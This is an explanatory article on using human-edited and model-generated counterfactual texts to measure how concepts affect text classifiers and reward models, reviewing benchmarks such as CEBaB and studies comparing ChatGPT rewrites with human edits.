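# Human-written and model-generated counterfactuals as ground truth for explaining text classifiers

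## Counterfactual texts and the missing ground truth

A counterfactual text is a text as it would read if one property had been different and everything not caused by that property had stayed the same. Researchers use such texts to find out what a language-processing model responds to. They run the model on the original and the counterfactual, and credit the difference in output to the changed property. The property, or concept, can be anything people can name in a text, such as praise of the food in a restaurant review or the age of the writer. Researchers who work on reward models usually call it an attribute.

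Nobody has the counterfactual text. A diner who enjoyed the lobster wrote one review, and the review the same diner would have written after a bad lobster does not exist. Researchers instead compute effects from a substitute text and score explanation methods by how close they come to those effects, so the scores are only as reliable as the substitute.

### Classifiers and reward models as functions

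A text classifier gives a text one score for each of several categories. A typical neural classifier turns the text into a long list of numbers, uses that list to compute a raw score for each category, and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A star-rating classifier, for instance, returns five probabilities, one for each rating from one to five stars.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers typically build one by fine-tuning a large language model, and use it as a proxy for human preference when training or evaluating other language models (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, *RATE*, 2025).

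Text classifiers and reward models are both functions from text to scores, so *f* can stand for either. To measure an effect, a researcher only needs to run *f* on two texts. Reward models add a complication because some attributes depend on the prompt. For example, a recipe is helpful when the prompt asks about cooking but useless when it asks about history.

### Concept effects, one text at a time and on average

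Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people edited, illustrate their method with the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing the food from good to bad gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a star-rating classifier returns the following probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean rating |
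|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Terrible lobster | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.23 |
| Difference | +0.18 | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.37 | −0.13 | −1.40 |

The five differences in the bottom row together make up the individual concept effect of food on this classifier for this review. The drop of 1.40 stars summarizes them.

The effect varies by review. A one-line review only about the pasta might lose 3.0 stars when the pasta changes from good to bad. A review mostly about the terrace might lose 0.9, and one by a writer already furious about an hour's wait might lose only 0.7, because its rating had little room left to fall. The average concept effect over the four reviews is −1.5 stars, which is close to the effect for the lobster review but only half the effect for the pasta review.

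Let *x* be the original text, *C* the concept, *c* its actual value and *c′* the new one. Let *U* be the background factors that also shaped the text, such as the rest of the evening and the writer's habits of style, and let *u* be their value for this text. *E* is the average over the texts that could result.

> Individual effect = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − f(x)
>
> Average effect = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

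*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the average version, working with images. It is the average treatment effect from statistics, with a concept as the treatment and a model's output as the outcome. Abraham and colleagues build their benchmark on the individual version because, they argue, the practical question is usually why a model gave a particular output for a particular input.

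The *do* marks an intervention, which Goyal and colleagues explain with a bicycle classifier. In their example, cars and bicycles tend to appear together in a set of photographs, and the classifier detects bicycles well without relying on cars. Selecting the photographs without cars also selects photographs with fewer bicycles, so the average bicycle score falls. Setting *do*(car = absent) instead means editing the cars out of the photographs and leaving the bicycles in place. The bicycle score then hardly changes, which is correct because the classifier doesn't rely on cars.

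Given a counterfactual text *x′*, the individual effect is the difference f(x′) − f(x), and the average effect is the mean of many such differences.

The word "counterfactual" also has an older and better-known use in this field, which is easy to confuse with this one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a rejected loan applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. This kind of explanation starts from an outcome and searches for the smallest change that produces it, whereas a concept effect measures the result of a chosen change, and zero is a valid result. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies the outcome-first approach to reward models, though for a given pair of responses the search may find no change that reverses the preference.

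### Confounders and mediators

Counterfactual texts are useful even when thousands of real reviews already praise or criticize the food, because the two groups of reviews differ in more than their opinion of the food. The difference between the classifier's average scores for the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of that opinion.

Take a made-up classifier that starts every review at one star, adds one star for good food and adds two for good service. The true effect of food on it is exactly one star. Now give it 100 reviews from a town where well-run restaurants tend to have both good cooks and good waiters:

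| | Good service | Bad service | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 40 reviews, 4 stars each | 10 reviews, 2 stars each | 3.6 |
| Bad food | 10 reviews, 3 stars each | 40 reviews, 1 star each | 1.4 |

The simple comparison puts the effect of food at 2.2 stars, more than double the true effect of one star. Service is a confounder because it affects the score and is correlated with food quality, since both depend on how well the restaurant is run. If the classifier gave no star for good food and responded only to service, the comparison would still put the effect of food at 1.2 stars.

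Reber and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models. If the negative responses in a dataset happen to contain more typos and sloppier formatting, the gap in average reward between positive and negative responses includes the effect of those flaws. Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the problem experimentally by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars in red and 90% of the vertical bars in green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring the bars did not change its predictions. Yet TCAV, a popular explanation method that relies on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0.

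In the restaurant table, confounding is easy to remove by comparing good and bad food within each column, which gives a difference of one star both times. But this works only because the table records service. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, stress that such an adjustment has to capture every confounder and that no test can confirm that it has. The problem is worse with text, because a text has so many properties that the data may contain no two reviews that differ only in the food.

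Mediators, by contrast, should be allowed to change. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from simulated processes, one of which produces personal statements for job applications. An applicant's gender influences the quality label there only through mediators such as education and work experience. A counterfactual text for gender should therefore let these change wherever the simulation makes them depend on gender. Swapping the pronouns but keeping the same work history measures the direct effect, which bypasses the mediators, rather than the total effect.

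Both quantities are legitimate. Someone checking whether a screening model reacts to gendered wording may well want the direct effect. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) recommend holding the confounders fixed and letting the mediators vary, and holding the mediators fixed too only when the aim is to measure the direct effect.

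Applying the rule requires assumptions about what causes what, and the text does not always settle them. Feder and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" obviously becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter is a consequence of where the writer lives. An editor without instructions on this point has to guess.

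### Why nobody can observe the true counterfactual

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the underlying difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A pupil can spend a year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, and the researcher sees only the test score under that programme. The researcher can't observe the score under the other programme, and so can't observe the effect on that pupil, which is the difference between the two scores.

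Half of this problem disappears for text models. The model produces the outcome, so a researcher can run it on both versions of a text if both exist, as Feder and colleagues observe. This is impossible with a pupil, who cannot take the same year twice. However, the researcher still lacks the second version of the text.

Writing the counterfactual correctly would take more than knowing that food quality influences reviews. Gat and colleagues point out that a true counterfactual requires the complete data-generating process, meaning the full chain of causes that led to the text and exactly how each one acts, as well as the background values behind this particular text. If the lobster had been terrible, the diner might have written the same sentence with one adjective changed, or three angry paragraphs about the kitchen with no mention of the decor. Both are plausible, and a classifier could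 score them very differently.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that two situations are alike enough for one to stand in for the other, for example that laboratory equipment behaves today as it did yesterday. Or a statistician can estimate the average effect from different units rather than the effect on each one, ideally after assigning treatments at random. Both approaches rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

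Researchers who use an edited text as a counterfactual assume that it can stand in for what the writer would have written. Averaging over many edited texts reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones, such as those an editor introduces by also correcting every typo.

Holland argued that a cause must be something to which the same unit could have been exposed or not, so schooling can be a cause but a pupil's gender or race cannot. Feder and colleagues report that researchers still dispute this, and that some prefer to intervene on proxies such as names. Holland's objection is much weaker in a simulation, where gender is a variable that a programmer can set.

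### Four stand-ins

The experiments in this field use four kinds of substitute for the missing text.

Human editors create a counterfactual by revising the original text to follow an instruction such as "make the service positive". For the lobster review, Abraham and colleagues give "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Editors have a sense of what a real reviewer would say, but they must be paid for each text.

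A rewrite is the same kind of edit, made by a language model instead of a person. The instruction to the model can also list the confounders to leave unchanged. Gat and colleagues illustrate this with the lobster review too. Their example rewrite matches the human edit word for word, which is not very surprising because the sentence has only seven words.

Matching looks for an existing text that has the desired concept value and otherwise resembles the original, instead of editing the original. For the lobster review, Gat and colleagues show the match "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." It agrees with the edit on food, service and ambiance, and neither mentions noise, but the dish and wording differ.

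Researchers produce a structural counterfactual using a text-generating process that they wrote themselves. They record every background input while the process generates the original text, then change one cause and run the process again with the same background inputs. The result is exact for that process, but the process is only a simplified model of how people come to write such texts.

Benchmark designers choose one type of counterfactual to compute the reference effect, which is the concept effect they treat as correct. Abraham and colleagues chose human edits. Toker and colleagues argue that effects computed from human edits are themselves approximations of something unobserved, and they chose structural counterfactuals. Reber and colleagues estimate effects on reward models without human-written references, starting from rewrites that they assume to be imperfect.

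### Three separate questions

It is tempting to ask whether a stand-in is "good" and leave it there. That runs together three questions which need different evidence.

Readers can check whether an edit changed the intended concept by labelling the new text. If the edit was meant to make the food bad, they should find that the review now complains about the food.

An edit makes an off-target change when it alters anything that the concept does not cause, such as tone, length, spelling or politeness. These changes are harder to check for because no checklist of them is complete.

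Reading a counterfactual text cannot show whether the effect measured with it equals the true effect, because the true effect depends on the model's output on a text that nobody has. Researchers can check this directly only when they control the process that generates the data, as Goyal and colleagues did with their coloured bars.

A counterfactual can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A rewrite that makes the waiter friendly and also fixes a spelling mistake changes the right concept but doesn't hold everything else fixed. The estimated effect will still be correct if spelling doesn't affect the classifier's output. Swapping the pronouns in the job application changes the gender and leaves every other word in place, but the estimated total effect of gender will be wrong whenever a different gender would have led to a different work history.

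## CEBaB: restaurant reviews edited by people

Before 2022, researchers had several methods for estimating a concept effect but no good way to tell which worked. Most comparisons either checked whether the methods agreed with one another or used synthetic texts. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) from edited restaurant reviews to test every method on the same real texts and against the same reference effects.

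### How people made the edits

CEBaB starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. It covers four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept is positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the review gives no opinion on it. A concept can therefore change in six ways (negative to positive, positive to unknown and so on), which makes 24 possible changes across the four concepts.

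Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, did the work in three phases. In the first, an editor received a review and a goal, such as making the service positive or hiding any opinion of the food, and had to meet it without changing anything else. Hiding the opinion of the food in the lobster review gives "Excellent decor, but rude waiter." The 183 editors earned $0.25 per edit and brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

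Five workers then labelled each text on all four concepts, and five workers gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. A label or rating counts as the majority if at least three of the five chose it. In 642 cases a worker labelled their own edit, but removing those labels changed the majority only 24 times.

By this measure the editors did very well, since the majority label for the target concept matches the goal in 99% of the edits. Annotators agreed a little less on the star ratings, and 88% of the texts have a majority rating.

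CEBaB measures effects using edit pairs. An edit pair is two texts that come from the same review and whose labels differ on only one concept. One of the texts can be the original review, or both can be edits. For example, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and "Excellent decor, but rude waiter" are both edits of a review in which the lobster was excellent, and they form a pair in which food changes from negative to unknown. There are about 3,500 pairs for food and about 1,600 for noise. In most of the noise pairs, one text is labeled negative and the other positive.

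Abraham and colleagues also measured the size of each edit by counting the characters that differ between the original and the edited text and dividing by the length of the longer one. Cutting the lobster from the toy review removes 12 of its 45 characters, a distance of 0.27. Across the dataset, the distances peak near 0.28 and again near 0.77. An editor who only deleted text would have to remove more than three quarters of a review to reach 0.77. So a good share of the edits are substantial rewrites, and only some are as small as one swapped adjective.

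The dataset has training, development and test sets. A review and all its edited versions stay in the same set, so that no classifier is tested on a version of a review it was trained on. If any text in such a group lacks a majority rating, the whole group goes into the training set, which ensures that every development and test text has a majority rating.

CEBaB has two training sets. The inclusive set has all 11,728 training texts, including the edits, and the exclusive set has 1,755 texts, one from each group. A classifier trained on a review together with its edited versions could learn the concept effects from the differences between them. Classifiers outside a benchmark rarely have such edited versions to train on, so Abraham and colleagues trained theirs on the exclusive set.

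### Effects on readers and on a classifier

Because people rated every text, Abraham and colleagues could use the edits to compute how much each concept matters to human readers as well as to a classifier, and they did both. Their main classifier was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which they fine-tuned to predict the star rating. The table gives average effects in stars, taking BERT's most probable rating as its output.

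| | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and for the most part they are. Changing bad food to good food raises people's ratings by 1.84 stars and BERT's by 1.90, and food has the largest effect and noise the smallest for both. Service is the largest exception, with an effect about 45% larger for BERT than for people. This difference doesn't count against the benchmark, because an explanation of BERT should report what changes BERT's output. The reference effect is therefore the change in that output,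 even where human readers would react differently.

The columns cover different reviews, so their averages need to be compared with care. If every column covered the same reviews, the human effects for food of going from negative to unknown and from unknown to positive would add up to the effect of going from negative to positive, which is 1.84. Instead they add up to 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39. Part of the difference between two columns therefore comes from which reviews the editors were given for each goal.

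### The error distance

An explanation method sees a text and a proposed change, and has to predict how the classifier's output would move. It doesn't see the edited text. Abraham and colleagues compare its prediction with the reference effect for each edit pair and average the distances:

> Error distance = average of Dist(r, e) over all edit pairs

Here *r* is the reference effect, f(x′) − f(x), for the two texts of a pair, and *e* is the explanation's estimate. With five star ratings, *r* and *e* are lists of five numbers. Abraham and colleagues use three versions of Dist:

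> L2 distance = ‖r − e‖
>
> Cosine distance = 1 − (r · e) / (‖r‖ ‖e‖)
>
> Norm difference = | ‖r‖ − ‖e‖ |

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. L2 measures errors in both direction and size. Cosine distance measures only errors in direction, meaning which ratings gain probability at the expense of which others, and the norm difference measures only errors in size.

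The invented figures for the lobster review show how cosine distance, L2 distance and norm difference can give different results. The list of five differences has a length of 0.60. An explanation with exactly half of each value has the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but its L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.30. An explanation with every sign reversed has a perfect norm difference of 0, but its cosine distance is 2, the worst possible, and its L2 distance is 1.20.

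### A simple baseline against published methods

Some of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested need only texts and the classifier's outputs. The simplest, which they call Approx, is a form of matching. It predicts the review's four concept labels, changes the label in question, and randomly picks an existing review with the resulting combination. Its estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two reviews. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four labels alone, then changes one label and reports how much the prediction changes. CONEXP subtracts the classifier's average output on reviews with the label's old value from its average on reviews with the new one. Confounders distort this simple comparison, and it gives every review the same estimate.

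The other methods work on the numbers inside the classifier. TCAV finds the direction in the classifier's internal representation that best separates texts with and without a concept, then measures how sensitive each output is to a small step in that direction. ConceptSHAP uses similar directions and credits each concept with its average contribution over all combinations of the other concepts, a rule from game theory. INLP erases a concept from the representation by repeatedly finding and removing a direction that reveals it, then reports how the output changes. CausaLM retrains the language model so that its representation no longer carries the concept but keeps the most closely correlated potential confounder. INLP and CausaLM can only simulate removing a concept, so they cannot really represent a change from bad food to good food.

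These are the error distances for BERT, averaged over five training runs. The random explainer subtracts one random set of probabilities from another.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
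| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that Approx did best overall, and they call this a starkly negative result for the field. INLP tied with Approx on cosine distance, since the 0.02 gap between them is within the variation between training runs. S-Learner did better than Approx on L2. No other method was best or tied for best on any of the three measures.

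Approx's lead does not extend to L2, though. S-Learner does best on that measure, and Approx barely improves on CONEXP, which ignores the review altogether. This is probably because Approx takes its estimate from one other diner's review, so anything peculiar to that review affects the estimate. S-Learner gives the same estimate to all reviews with the same labels, so its estimates behave like averages. Averages tend to be closer to the target but too small, which would explain why S-Learner does well on L2 but poorly on the norm difference. Gat and colleagues later found that averaging over several counterfactuals improved every method they tried, which fits this explanation.

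The methods are also given different information, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Approx and S-Learner receive the direction of the change and the predicted labels, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP receive neither. A method that gives the same answer whether the food gets better or worse can hardly score well on direction, and TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00 is no better than chance. INLP's cosine result is more impressive given this disadvantage, but it depends on the classifier. When the researchers explained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, instead of BERT, INLP's cosine distance rose to 1.00 and S-Learner equalled or beat Approx on all three measures.

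The ranking changes again when the task has only two categories, positive and negative. For BERT, Approx then has an L2 distance of 0.19 and S-Learner has 0.31. Choosing a real review with the right labels seems to be a strong approach when the classifier only has to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

### What the labels check

All these scores assume that the human edit changed the intended concept and nothing else. The labels are good evidence that the intended concept changed. They also partly test whether anything else did, because both texts in an edit pair must have the same labels on the other three concepts. An edit that made the food worse and the waiter ruder would fail this test. But nobody labelled price, or the review's length, spelling or general mood, so the labels can't rule out changes to those.

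Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of eight edit pairs, three of which contain changes of this kind. In one, the text with negative ambiance reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the text with unknown ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of the five labellers agreed that the ambiance in the second text is unknown, so the pair is valid. The rating rises from one star to five. In the benchmark, the whole rise counts as the effect of removing a complaint about ambiance, even though the editor reversed the verdict on the entire afternoon.

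Another pair starts from "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." The editor had to make the review negative about noise and wrote "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant." The noise label is now correct, but the complaint about hotels has disappeared, and a mild remark has become a harsh one. In the third case, two versions of a jazz brunch review should differ only in the service, but one calls the ambiance "quiet" and the other misspells the word as "quite" twice. A classifier may well ignore the misspelling, but it is unlikely to ignore the change from "hated" to "loved".

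Abraham and colleagues checked one property outside the four concepts: whether editors left a recognizable personal style in their texts. They trained a model to guess which worker had written each text. Among the ten most productive workers, it was right 14% of the time, against 10% for random guessing, so personal style is faint. But because the test only compares editors with each other, it can't detect a habit they all share, such as writing more bluntly than real diners do.

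Gao and Chen (2024) show mathematically in *MCCE* that an explanation method which models the classifier's output as a weighted sum of labelled concepts can get the weights wrong when unlabelled concepts also matter, because these act as confounders. To test this on CEBaB, they hid some of the four labels from the explanation methods. S-Learner's L2 distance for BERT was 1.10 with one concept hidden and 1.29 with two. Their own method tries to recover the missing information from the text, and its error rose only from 0.99 to 1.02.

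Because this experiment still uses the human edits as the reference, it shows how missing labels affect an explanation but not how they affect the reference itself. If editors who make the food sound bad also tend to add that the meal was overpriced, the reference effect for food will include the effect of that remark, and nobody could detect this from CEBaB's labels.

### One edit out of many

Even if an edit made no off-target changes, there would still be a statistical problem, because the individual effect is an average over all the reviews this diner might have written after the changed meal, and CEBaB has only one worker's text to estimate it from.

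Suppose two editors each rewrite the same review to make the lobster sound terrible. One swaps an adjective, and the classifier's rating drops by 1.4 stars. The other adds that the diners sent the dish back, and the rating drops by 2.2. If these are the only two possible texts and they are equally likely, the true effect is the average, −1.8. An explanation that reports −1.8 will be off by 0.4 whichever edit the benchmark contains.

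Write the reference effect from one edit as

> r = τ + b + ε

where τ is the true individual effect, *b* is a bias that editors introduce systematically, and ε is the accident of this particular edit, which averages to zero. Averaging the effects over many reviews removes most of ε but not *b*. The error distance keeps both, because the benchmark takes the distance for each pair first and averages afterwards. The expected squared L2 distance of a perfect explanation is

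> E‖r − τ‖² = ‖b‖² + E‖ε‖²

which is above zero even if the editors have no bias at all. Nobody should expect an explanation to reach an error distance of 0 on CEBaB, and the lowest value that a correct explanation could reach is unknown. The random part does less harm to rankings. All the methods face the same edits, so ε handicaps them about equally, unless a method can somehow anticipate how the editors write.

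One could object that only one text is correct, because the same diner, in the same mood and with the same writing habits, would have written one particular review. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) describes the process this way, with one background variable for the experience at the restaurant and another for the circumstances of writing. If both are fixed, only one review is possible and there is nothing to average over. The definition that Abraham and colleagues use fixes only the experience, though under either definition the worker has to guess what the diner would have written.

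Toker and colleagues state that a single counterfactual gives the exact effect if the process that writes the text is deterministic, so that the same background inputs and concept values always lead to the same words. Unlike a crowdworker, a simulation can meet this condition. They mention collecting several counterfactuals for each text and averaging over them when the process is partly random.

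For 176 combinations of a review and a goal, CEBaB contains two different edits, which provide a small sample for judging how much the choice of edit matters. Abraham and colleagues compared the star ratings that people gave to the two versions. Both versions have a majority rating in 132 of these pairs, and most of those pairs differ by at most one star. Most pairs also differ only slightly when the average of the five ratings is used instead. They conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major effect on the final rating.

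That is somewhat reassuring, but one star is larger than the average effect of changing service from bad to good (0.98 stars) or of doing the same for noise (0.72). If two edits with the same goal often differed by a full star, the choice of editor would affect a single review's rating as much as the concept does. The majority rating probably exaggerates the problem, because it has to be a whole number and one changed vote can move it by a star. Some of the disagreement must also come from the raters, who don't always give the same text the same rating.

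More importantly, these are human ratings, while the reference effects come from the classifier. Settling the matter would require the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two edits, which Abraham and colleagues don't report. Their texts and fine-tuned classifiers are public, so the difference would be easy to calculate, although 176 pairs out of nearly 13,000 edits would give only a rough answer. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes an earlier set of film reviews, each revised by two workers, but the published agreement figures compare which positions in the text the workers edited and don't measure the effect on a classifier.

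### Edited and sampled reviews as training data

Human edits can also be used to train explanation methods. Abraham and colleagues deliberately withheld the training-set edits from the methods they tested. Wu and colleagues trained on those edits and compared the results with training on sampled matching reviews. Their experiment is the most direct evidence from CEBaB on how much is lost by replacing a human edit with a matching review.

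The explanation method, called a Causal Proxy Model, starts as a copy of the classifier. In the simpler of two versions, the copy receives the original review followed by a special marker for the proposed change, for example that the food becomes negative. It is trained to approximate the classifier's output on the counterfactual text, and to match the classifier's output on the original review when there is no marker. After training, it needs only a review and a marker to predict the classifier's output on the counterfactual text.

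The second version reserves a part of the copy's internal activations for each concept instead of using a marker. To simulate bad food, Wu and colleagues overwrite the food part with the copy's activations for another review with bad food. Training then forces the copy to use that part to store the information it needs about food.

Wu and colleagues trained both versions on two sets of pairs. One has 19,684 pairs built from human edits, with each pair used in both directions. The other has 74,574 pairs of separate reviews that have the same labels on three concepts and the desired difference on the fourth, plus some pairs without any change. They tested all the models on the same human-edited test pairs. The table gives the error distances for the version with markers. RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT, and the LSTM is an older type of network.

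| Classifier | L2: sampled | Edited | Cosine: sampled | Edited | Norm difference: sampled | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| LSTM | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Training on human edits lowers the L2 distance by 21% to 30% compared with training on sampled pairs, although the sampled set has nearly four times as many pairs. The version with overwritten activations improves similarly, from 0.60 to 0.45 for BERT. Sampled pairs are still useful, since a Causal Proxy Model trained only on them achieves a lower L2 distance for BERT than the 0.74 of the best earlier method.

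The edits help only a method that can use the link between versions of the same review. When Wu and colleagues added the edited texts to S-Learner's training data, its L2 distance for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. S-Learner reduces every review to four labels, so it can't use that link.

Wu and colleagues think the gap arises because better counterfactuals in training lead to better explanations. This is plausible, since a human edit usually leaves more of the original in place than a match does, so the copy's training data contains less irrelevant variation.

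However, the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two kinds of pairs draw on different numbers of texts. The sampled pairs recombine the 1,755 texts in the exclusive training set, whereas the edited pairs draw on all 11,728 texts in the inclusive set. Some of the edited pairs' advantage may come from this greater variety. A fairer comparison would sample matches from a pool of the same size.

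The other difficulty is that the test also uses human edits. The workers come from the same pool, and some contributed to both the training and the test texts. A model trained on their edits can learn their common habits, the *b* in the equation above. Predicting those habits lowers its error distance whether or not a real diner would share them.

Wu and colleagues also ran Approx with the human-edited texts added to the pool from which it draws matches. For BERT, its L2 distance fell from 0.81 to 0.79 and its cosine distance from 0.60 to 0.56. We would expect a larger drop if edited texts mainly resembled each other in style, so the Causal Proxy Models' advantage probably doesn't come from the wording of the edits. But Approx never compares a review with an edited version of itself, so the result can't rule out that the workers share a habit in how much of a review they change.

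## Do the edits change what they were meant to change?

CEBaB's editors made the intended change in 99% of cases, which sets a high standard for any language model meant to replace them. Most of the evidence on how often rewrites succeed comes from related research that uses edited texts to train more reliable classifiers. The goal there is usually to change the label itself, for example by making a negative film review positive or a hateful message harmless. The label flip rate is the share of edited texts whose label changed as intended.

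### Edits that train better classifiers

Negative film reviews mention horror more often than positive ones do, so a classifier can learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tried to fix this by paying online workers $0.65 per review to revise the text so that the opposite label applied, it stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. A worker who turns a negative review into a positive one has no reason to delete "horror". When the originals and edits are combined into what researchers call counterfactually augmented data, the word therefore appears about equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either.

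Some edits were very small. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the score in the text from 3 out of 10 to 8. Kaushik and colleagues read every edited review and rejected only about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam.

A simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly labelled 80% of original test reviews but only 51% of edited ones, which is no better than guessing. After training on originals and edits together, it got 84% of the originals and 87% of the edited ones right. BERT depended less on accidental clues, but training it on originals and edits, rather than on the same number of unedited reviews, still raised its accuracy from 80% to 85% on Amazon reviews and from 79% to 83% on Twitter messages.

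In the same experiment, BERT distinguished edited reviews from original ones with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike the test of personal style in CEBaB, this test compares the workers with the original writers, and it suggests that the workers share habits. A classifier under study could respond to those habits as well as to the sentiment, which is a reason for caution about using human edits as stand-ins.

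*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses similar edits for testing instead of training. People who know a dataset well make small changes to its test examples, usually so that the correct label changes, and check whether a model's answers change accordingly. The resulting group of nearly identical examples is called a contrast set.

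### ChatGPT against human editors

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could take over the editing for classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. They took the human edits from two earlier projects. Crowdworkers in one had made sexist messages non-sexist, while expert annotators in the other had made hateful messages harmless and harmless messages hateful. Both projects had already removed the edits that failed.

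Three models supplied the rewrites. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model, received instructions similar to the crowdworkers'. Polyjuice, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, makes a chosen kind of change, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, without targeting a particular label. Sen and colleagues trained on the rewrites without checking their labels because they wanted to know what a fully automatic process would produce.

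All the classifiers were trained on the same amount of data. Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, where the human edits changed the label in only one direction. The classifiers were tested on three outside datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, plus HateCheck, a collection of difficult cases.

On the outside hate-speech data, human edits produced the best classifiers and ChatGPT's came close. For sexism, a mixture of human edits and rewrites did best. Rewrites from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly on both tasks. Sen and colleagues tested some of the differences between the leading training sets and found them statistically significant in all but one training run. However, with more than 30,000 outside test texts for sexism and nearly 70,000 for hate speech, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

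They then examined 100 rewrites from each model for each task. Two of them labelled the rewrites without seeing the originals and found that 57% of the sexism rewrites and 70% of the hate-speech rewrites had not flipped the label. ChatGPT failed 14% of the time for sexism and 42% for hate speech, which implies combined failure rates of about 79% and 84% for Flan-T5 and Polyjuice.

Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a generalization about the sexes. Polyjuice turned "women should not cut men's hair" into "men shouldn't cut men's hair". ChatGPT did better, changing "Women have more intuition than men" to "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender", but it replaced nearly the whole sentence.

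| | Words changed: sexism | Hate speech | Similarity to original: sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Sen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to changes that were too small. That can't be the whole explanation for the failures on sexism, since people changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5 did but chose better ones, as when they changed "a Woman's role" to "a coworker's role".

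For sexism, ChatGPT changed almost five times as many words as people did. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) reports the same tendency for several language models on three tasks. Their rewrites were fluent, but the models had trouble keeping the changes small. When the edits are used to estimate a concept's effect, any unnecessary change may alter something other than that concept.

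ChatGPT's high failure rate for hate speech probably has another cause. Half the task was to make harmless messages hateful, and ChatGPT often refused. The filter caught only refusals that contained one stock phrase, so the others entered the training data labelled as hate speech. When ChatGPT did comply, its rewrites could be repetitive. The five hate-speech rewrites that were easiest for a classifier to learn all came from ChatGPT and all contain the word "filthy". One of them is about the coronavirus and insults no group of people.

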